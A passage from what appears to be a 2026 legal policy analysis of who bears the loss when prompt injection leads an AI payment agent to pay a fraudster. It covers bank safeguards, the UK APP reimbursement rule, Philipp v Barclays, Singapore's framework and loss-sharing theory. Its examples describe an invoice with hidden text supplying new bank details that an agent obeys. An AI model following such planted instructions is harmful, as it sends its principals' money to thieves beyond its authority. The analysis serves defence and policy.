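The most defensible arrangement for the manufacturer's wires would combine four of these measures. The agent would have its own credential, the bank would pay only approved accounts, and an employee would call the vendor before approving each new account. No court has required this combination. A bank could probably still defend an ordinary multifactor login if it believed a clerk was sending the wires, but it would have a much harder case if it knew the sender was an unattended agent and offered no check on the order.

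| Safeguard | Would it have stopped the $180,000 wire? | What it checks | Evidence of general use | Likely treatment in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate credential | No | The sender | Strong for multifactor logins, weak for credentials issued to agents | Acceptable, but doubtful alone if the bank knows an agent pays unattended |
| Spending limit | Only if set below $180,000 | The size of the payment | Strong | Courts differ on whether it is a security procedure; binding as a written restriction |
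| Approved accounts | Yes, if the agent couldn't edit the list | The order | Limited for wires | Strong, because the bank must obey the list |
| Call to a known number | Yes, if an employee called the vendor | The order | Strong for businesses, weaker for banks | Strong if agreed; the result depends on who had to call |
| Human approval | Yes, if the approver noticed the new account | The order | Strong | Strong, even if the customer refused it in writing |
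| Monitoring | Perhaps | Whether the order is unusual | Growing, especially for ACH | Useful as evidence of what similar banks do; enforceable only if agreed |
| Payee-name check | Yes, if the names differed and the bank held the wire | The order | Weak in the US | Hard to insist on without an agreement |
| Signed logs | No | Nothing before payment | Strong for banks' own systems | Evidence, not a security procedure |

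## The United Kingdom's reimbursement rule and the arguments over dividing the loss

Even good safeguards will let some injected payments through, so the law needs a rule for who bears those losses. In the United States, a consumer whom a thief tricks into sending money usually can't recover it from her bank. In the United Kingdom, banks have had to reimburse most such victims since October 2024. But the authorities wrote that rule with human victims in mind, and it may not protect a customer when the thief tricks her software instead.

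### Two routes to a refund

The Payment Services Regulations 2017 cover payments that the customer did not authorize. Under regulation 67, a payment is authorized only if the customer consented to it in the way she agreed with her bank, and she can consent in advance to a series of payments. If she did not consent, the bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day after she reports the payment. The bank has the burden of proof, and a record of a correct login is not necessarily enough.

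A customer who was grossly negligent with her login details can lose the whole amount. Coyle writes in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* that the meaning of gross negligence depends heavily on context. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides customers' complaints against banks, may treat payments as authorized if the customer gave someone unrestricted use of a card and PIN. But it often upholds complaints when the pattern of payments suggests fraud.

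In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the victim sends the money herself, for example to a fake builder or a caller claiming to be from her bank. Because she consented to the payment, the 2017 regulations generally give her no refund. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) filled that gap with a reimbursement rule that took effect on October 7, 2024. It protects consumers, charities with income below £1 million, and microenterprises (businesses with fewer than ten employees and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million).

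According to the PSR's *One year on*, the rule covers payments between UK accounts through Faster Payments, which carries most everyday transfers, and CHAPS, which carries large ones. Its exclusions include debit and credit card payments, international transfers and cryptocurrency payments, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*.

| | Unauthorized payment | APP fraud |
|---|---|---|
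| Who can claim | Any customer, though larger businesses can contract out of some protections | Consumers, microenterprises and small charities |
| Cap | None | £85,000 per claim |
| Customer's share | Up to £35 in some cases | An excess of up to £100, which a bank can't charge customers whose vulnerability contributed to the loss |
| Customer bears everything | Fraud, or gross negligence with login details | Fraud, or gross negligence in meeting the duty of care |
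| Who pays | The customer's bank | The customer's bank and the thief's bank, half each |
| Normal deadline | Next business day | Five business days, which the bank can pause to investigate |

The PSR planned a cap of £415,000 but cut it after the industry objected, according to The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*.

The customer's duty of care requires her to pay attention to specific warnings from her bank or the authorities, report the fraud promptly, answer the bank's reasonable questions, and report the fraud to the police or let the bank do so. The bank can refuse a refund for a lapse only if it proves that she was grossly negligent, and it can't rely on this exception if a vulnerability made her less able to protect herself.

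The even split gives the thief's bank a reason to look for accounts that criminals use to collect money. In Studco, by contrast, the American credit union that received the money owed nothing.

Credit card purchases follow different rules. Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes the card issuer share the seller's liability for many purchases. The consumer group Which? has warned the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the main financial regulator, that an issuer may try to avoid this liability if a third party's shopping agent stood between the buyer and the seller.

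### Results so far

By the end of March 2026, banks had reimbursed victims £316 million, or 88% of the money lost to covered scams since the rule began, according to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026). They reimbursed £249.6 million of that in the latest twelve months, according to PSR (2026).

However, roughly three in ten claims fell outside the rule in its first six months. Customers made about 109,000 claims, of which 77,000 were in scope, according to Credit Connect's *£66m returned to APP scam victims* (2025).

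The consultancy Frontier Economics reviewed the policy for the regulator. It estimated that the rule had reduced APP fraud losses by £73 million a year and the number of scams by nearly 35,000, as PSR reports. Firms now reimburse 97% for claims in scope but only 65% for all claims, up from 54% before the rule. (Frontier dates scams by when they happened, so its figures don't match the regulator's own.)

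The firms that previously had the most fraud improved the most, as one would expect if liability made banks more careful, although unusually bad figures also tend to improve by themselves. Frontier Economics' *Independent APP scams evaluation* finds that the measured benefits appear to exceed the measured costs, but it covers only the first year.

### A microbusiness and a £900 invoice

RUSI tests both routes on a microbusiness that lets an AI agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that gives new bank details, and the agent pays him. Suppose the invoice is for £900, nobody recovers the money, and the bank charges the full excess when it can.

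| How the law classifies the payment | The business recovers | Its bank pays | The thief's bank pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized | £900 | £900 | Nothing |
| Authorized, and covered as APP fraud | £800 | £400 | £400 |
| Authorized, but not covered | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The owner would first claim that the payment was unauthorized, because she let the agent pay her suppliers and the thief is not one of them. Linklaters uses similar language, warning that prompt injection can make an agent send "unauthorised payments." The bank would answer that UK law allows consent in advance and that she gave it when she connected the agent. As in American law, much depends on whether she had limited the agent to bank details already on file.

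If the payment was authorized, the owner would turn to the reimbursement rule. Her business is small enough to qualify, and the amount is far below the cap. But the rule defines a scam as a case in which a fraudster uses dishonesty to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into sending money. The bank would argue that the thief deceived a program and that nobody at the business believed anything false about the payment.

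The bank can therefore argue that the owner authorized the payment, because she consented in general terms, and that nobody deceived her, because she did not look at the invoice. If she had read the same invoice and paid it herself, she would probably recover £800.

She could reasonably reply that the rule's definition of "consumer" includes a microenterprise, so the victim is the business, and a thief who manipulates the system through which a business pays its bills has arguably manipulated the business. In English criminal law, a false statement submitted to a device can already amount to fraud under the Fraud Act 2006, even if no human receives it. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which required the PSR to write the reimbursement rule, is also worded more broadly than the rule and covers payments that follow "fraud or dishonesty." The regulator could therefore probably extend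 the rule to deceived software without a new act of Parliament.

The owner could also argue that the bank failed to authenticate the payment properly. UK rules generally require at least two independent checks on the payer before an electronic payment, and for online payments the payer must know the amount and the payee. Pinsent Masons' *Agentic AI poses new challenges around online payments* quotes the firm's lawyer David Tilbury on ways an agent can work within these rules. For example, a customer can put a payee on a trusted list so that later payments to that payee need no fresh check. The thief's account would not be on such a list. If the bank let the agent pay a new account without a legally required check, Coyle's explanation suggests that the bank would generally have to refund the money.

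That argument may weaken. *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), the UK government's proposal to reform the 2017 regulations, repeats a commitment to revoke the detailed authentication rules so that the FCA can replace them with more flexible ones.

UK banks usually warn a payer if the name she entered doesn't match the recipient's account, but an agent using the bank's website would receive the warning instead. If the agent ignored it, the bank could argue that the business had disregarded a warning. But it would struggle to prove that an owner who never saw the warning was grossly negligent, so it might argue instead that giving unattended software access to her account was grossly negligent.

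The Financial Ombudsman Service may resolve cases like this before any court does. Microenterprises can complain to it for free, and it decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances. An ombudsman would probably be reluctant to let a bank win under both sets of rules by relying on the same fact, though RUSI is right that the rules leave the question open.

The manufacturer in the invoice example would be worse off than the microbusiness if it operated in the UK. It is probably too large to qualify under the reimbursement rule, which would cover less than half of a £180,000 payment even if it applied. The manufacturer could still claim that the payment was unauthorized, but its contract may have removed the rule that makes the bank prove its case.

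### Philipp v Barclays

A customer outside the reimbursement rule may have a claim under the common law. The leading case is Philipp v Barclays Bank UK, which the UK Supreme Court decided in July 2023. In 2018, fraudsters convinced Fiona Philipp and her husband that they were helping an official investigation. She told Barclays to send £700,000 in two payments to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. She later argued that the bank should have refused because it had reason to suspect fraud.

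Her claim relied on the Quincecare duty, named after a 1988 decision. If a bank has reasonable grounds to believe that a customer's agent, such as a company director, is trying to steal from the customer, the duty requires the bank to check that the customer authorized the agent's order before carrying it out.

Lord Leggatt, writing for the court, treated this as part of a bank's ordinary duty to use reasonable care when carrying out a customer's instructions. A dishonest director has no authority to order a payment that defrauds the company, so a bank that sees signs of fraud has to check. Philipp gave Barclays clear instructions personally, so the bank had no reason to doubt her authority and had a duty to pay. The court let her continue only with a narrower claim that the bank had been too slow in trying to recover the money.

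A bank facing a claim over an injected payment would say that the Philipp decision protects it. It would argue that software is not a legal agent and can't be dishonest, so an order from the customer's software is the customer's own order, just as Mrs Philipp's orders were hers.

The customer would answer that Leggatt's reasoning depends on the customer's authority for the payment. Philipp had decided to make her payments, even though fraudsters had misled her. When hidden text redirects an AI agent, nobody with authority decides to pay the thief. If a bank knows that a program is sending the orders and has good reason to doubt that the customer wants a particular one, it has to ask what the customer's instructions are before it can follow them. This seems the better reading, although English courts have yet to rule on it.

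Even so, the duty would rarely help with a single payment. In the invoice example, the bank saw a familiar payee with a new account number, which is probably too little to require a check. If the agent sent ninety payments to strangers in an hour, the bank would have much stronger grounds for doubt. UK law also lets banks delay certain payments by up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect APP fraud and need to contact the customer. But here too, it is unclear whether tricking software counts as APP fraud. A bank may also use its contract with a business to narrow its common-law duty.

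### UK authorities on agent payments in 2026

British authorities considered whether to change the rules for much of 2026. In March, the FCA said it would consider whether agent payments needed new regulation. Payment Expert (2026) called this a notable step beyond the FCA's usual practice of applying existing rules to new technology.

In its July consultation on the 2017 regulations, the government acknowledges that they predate the development of AI and asks whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorized payments need updating for agents. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), an article by the British law firm Ashfords, adds that the government, in a separate plan, identifies uncertainty about liability, consent and fraud as a material barrier to the use of AI in finance.

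Also in July, *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) advised the FCA on the future of retail finance. Mills describes people moving along a spectrum from using AI as a tool, to approving what it prepares, to observing while it acts within agreed limits. He argues that accountability becomes harder to trace as agents take on more. His consumer research found that about 26% of people trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and that few realize the formal routes to compensation would not apply.

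Mills also recommends building the foundations for agent-led finance. According to Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, these include a verifiable identity for each agent and a way for consumers to give it limited, revocable authority. In October the FCA announced plans for a framework covering identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, as reported in PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

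The most specific statement came on November 24, when the FCA published its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that regulated firms should work out how to recognize an agent, what its user has consented to and what it may do. They should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent orders and what liabilities would follow. As Albu describes it, the guidance does not specify who bears the loss.

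On October 30, the FCA and the UK's competition, data protection and communications regulators issued a joint statement explaining how existing law applies to personal AI agents (DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026)). They followed it with a letter to ministers on November 16.

The PSR, which the government is merging into the FCA, may have an earlier chance to close the gap. It planned a formal consultation on the reimbursement rule for December 2026, partly because victims outside the rule still get inconsistent results, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026). One sentence stating that deceiving a customer's software counts as deceiving the customer would settle the microbusiness's second claim.

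### Singapore's order of payment

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 16, 2024, divides some fraud losses based on who failed to do a listed task. It covers phishing in which a consumer enters her login details on a fake website and a thief then uses them.

The framework gives banks and telephone companies specific duties. A bank must, for example, send immediate alerts about outgoing payments, watch for fraud in real time and let customers block their accounts at any hour. A telephone company must filter scam text messages. If the bank failed in any of its duties, it bears the whole loss. If only the telephone company failed, it pays. If both met their duties, the consumer bears the loss.

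Singapore's framework would not cover an injected payment, because the thief doesn't obtain a login through a fake website, but its design could be adapted. The bank would pay first if it had ignored a limit on the agent's powers, the supplier would pay next if it had let an invoice change a payee's bank details, and the customer would bear any remaining loss. Each company would know exactly what it must do, but a careful customer could still lose everything if both companies had complied. The UK rule protects that customer better, because she doesn't have to show that any company made a mistake.

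### Three principles for dividing a loss

Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin set out a general method in *A Theory of Loss Allocation for Consumer Payments* (1987), an article in the Texas Law Review that lawyers still use to discuss payment fraud. They proposed three principles:

- Loss spreading places the loss on the party that can absorb it most cheaply, usually by dividing it among many customers or insuring against it.
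- Loss reduction places it on the party that can prevent it most cheaply. This includes inventing better defenses as well as using existing ones, and it works only if the party will respond to the rule.
- Loss imposition favors clear and simple rules, because deciding who was at fault costs money too.

For consumer payments, Cooter and Rubin favored leaving a small, fixed part of the loss with the consumer and putting the rest on the bank. The UK excess of up to £100 works in much the same way. Their theory fits a household better than the manufacturer, which can buy insurance and train staff. They also wrote about disputes mainly between a consumer and a bank, whereas a payment sent by an AI agent also involves the agent's supplier, which has considerable power to prevent the fraud.

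### What prevention costs each party

Applying the loss-reduction principle requires costs and success rates, and nobody has published good figures for agents, so the table below uses invented ones. It starts from the earlier estimate that the manufacturer sends 0.2 fraudulent payments a year, for an expected loss of $30,000, and assumes that 100 of its payments each year go to new accounts.

| Party | Precaution | Yearly cost for this customer | Expected loss prevented | Net saving |
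|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Calls the vendor before paying each new account, at $10 a call | $1,000 | 90%, or $27,000 | $26,000 |
| Its bank | Holds and confirms each of those payments, at $20 each | $2,000 | 50%, or $15,000 | $13,000 |
| Supplier | Spends $2 million a year, across 1,000 customers, on a design that stops invoices from choosing accounts | $2,000 | 80%, or $24,000 | $22,000 |
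| Thief's bank | Reviews 200 alerts on incoming payments, at $10 each | $2,000 | One-third, or $10,000 | $8,000 |

Each precaution is worth its cost on its own, but the savings overlap. Once the manufacturer makes its calls, only $3,000 of expected loss remains. If the other measures stop the same share of the remaining fraud, the supplier's design would save $2,400 at a cost of $2,000, and the bank's checks would save $1,500 at the same cost. On these figures, the manufacturer should make the calls and the bank should not run its checks.

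That conclusion assumes that every business makes the calls. If only a third do, the average net saving drops from $26,000 to about $8,700, well below the $22,000 saving from the supplier's design decision. The calls save more only if more than about 85% of businesses make them. The supplier's decision protects all 1,000 customers, including those that have never thought about hidden text.

The supplier's advantage depends on its size. With fewer than 84 customers, it would spend more on the design than the design prevented in losses. A supplier that small might do better to buy the protection from someone else or leave payments out of its product.

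### The case for leaving the loss with the account holder

The large American banks' new terms place the loss on the account holder, and OpenAI's terms are similar. The account holder chose the agent, decided which documents it could read and gave it power to pay. The account holder also benefits, since it no longer employs a clerk to enter bills. Its precaution is the cheapest in the calculation. If someone else paid for every loss, a business would have less reason to telephone its vendors, and careful customers would pay for careless ones through higher fees.

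The best reply is that many account holders can't or won't change their behavior in response to the rule. A homeowner can't inspect a model's defenses, and she may not learn what her bank's terms say until after the fraud. A $4,000 loss also hurts her far more than it hurts a bank. Ashfords argues that agents would be difficult to trust if users bore the risk of every payment the system technically permits.

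That reply is weaker for the manufacturer, because a company that sends $180,000 wires can read a contract, buy insurance and require a phone call to confirm a payment. There is a good case for making it bear a substantial part of the loss, at least if its bank and supplier told it how the agent could fail.

### The case for making the bank pay

The PSR adopted this view for human victims, and its rule is the strongest practical evidence for the view. A bank with 100,000 business customers can easily spread a $150,000 loss among them, at $1.50 each. It also sees payments across all its accounts and can build one fraud check that protects every customer. Frontier's review suggests that liability made British banks prevent more fraud as well as pay for it.

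Critics answer that customers who expect a refund will become careless. PSR's *The story so far* considers this concern, and the regulator later surveyed victims. FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week* reports that those who had received refunds said they felt more alert to fraud. The survey is weak evidence about agents because it measured how people felt after being deceived, whereas a business decides in advance whether to pay for human approval, and a promised refund could change that decision.

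A better reply is that the bank never receives the invoice, and an injected payment may look normal to it. If the law makes the bank cover losses caused by an agent it can't inspect, the bank may block the agent, as several large American banks have. The FCA has asked whether firms should accept agent payments at all, which leaves British banks the same option. Customers would then lose a useful service, or would give agents their passwords without telling the bank.

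A bank that accepts agents could limit this risk by charging for unattended payments or offering lower limits. Those options make bank liability more practical for small payments, which cost little to refund, than for six-figure wires.

### The case for making the supplier pay

In November remarks reported by PYMNTS, a New York enforcement attorney said AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions. Coyle doesn't propose a specific rule but objects that users and payment firms now bear losses while the companies that design and deploy AI often avoid strict liability.

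The supplier alone controls much of the agent's resistance to prompt injection. It can study attacks on all its customers, fix a weakness for everyone, and include the cost of remaining losses in its price. Under most existing contracts it bears little of the loss, so it has a weak legal incentive to find and fix weaknesses.

The supplier doesn't need to bear the entire loss to have that incentive. Suppose it owed only $24,000 for each fraudulent payment, which is a year's fees in the earlier example of a capped contract. Its expected cost for the manufacturer's account would be $4,800 a year. A design that stopped 80% of the fraud would save the supplier $3,840 and cost it $2,000, so the supplier would still build it.

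UK law already applies a version of supplier liability to payment initiation services, which are regulated businesses that order payments from customers' bank accounts. If a service is responsible for an unauthorized payment, the customer's bank refunds her and then recovers the money from the service. The service must prove that no technical fault or other deficiency in its system affected the payment, and it must carry insurance or a similar guarantee. An AI company whose agent orders payments from customers' accounts may need the same authorization. Albu reports that the FCA warned technology companies that calling themselves technology providers does not exempt them. A service whose agent obeyed hidden text would have difficulty showing that its system had no deficiency. But this protection again applies only if the payment was unauthorized.

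The main argument against supplier liability is that the customer decides what the agent may do, and can switch off a safeguard the supplier recommends, such as a list of approved accounts. Ashfords warns that making the provider responsible for every unexpected outcome could make useful automation uneconomic. Some suppliers are also too small to pay a large claim, and the company that trained the underlying model may not know that anyone is using it to send wires. These objections are good reasons to limit the supplier's liability and to give it a defense when the customer disabled a safeguard, but less convincing reasons for it to pay nothing.

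### The case for sharing the loss

British lawyers have mostly argued for sharing the loss in some form. Tilbury points out that payment disputes traditionally involve consumers, payment firms and merchants, while agents add the model's developer and the business that deploys it. He wants contracts to define when an agent acts for its user and how the parties share losses. Ashfords would look at the quality of the permissions, the safeguards and each party's conduct. Pinsent Masons also sees a need for regulation that clearly allocates liability.

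Sharing the loss gives several parties a reason to take precautions, which is useful when no single measure stops every fraud. But deciding each party's share can be expensive. To compare the conduct of the owner, the bank and the supplier in the microbusiness example, someone would have to examine the invoice, the agent's logs and perhaps the model itself. An expert could easily charge more than the £900 in dispute. Contracts also can't bind a company that never signed them, such as the thief's bank.

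Fixed shares avoid most of that expense. Under the UK rule, nobody has to decide which of the two banks was more careless. A scheme for agents could add a fixed share for the agent's supplier. On the £900 invoice, the owner could bear £100, and the supplier and the two banks could pay about £267 each. The shares would sometimes be unfair to a company that did nothing wrong, but each company would know its share in advance and could account for it in its prices.

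A £100 excess would give the manufacturer little reason to protect a £180,000 payment. For large business payments, a percentage excess would work better than a flat one, and the sums would justify checking whether each party had done a short list of required tasks, as Singapore does. A deployer that turned off its supplier's approved-account list would take over the supplier's share of the loss. A business that built its own agent from a freely downloadable model would also bear that share, because it would have no supplier to cover it.
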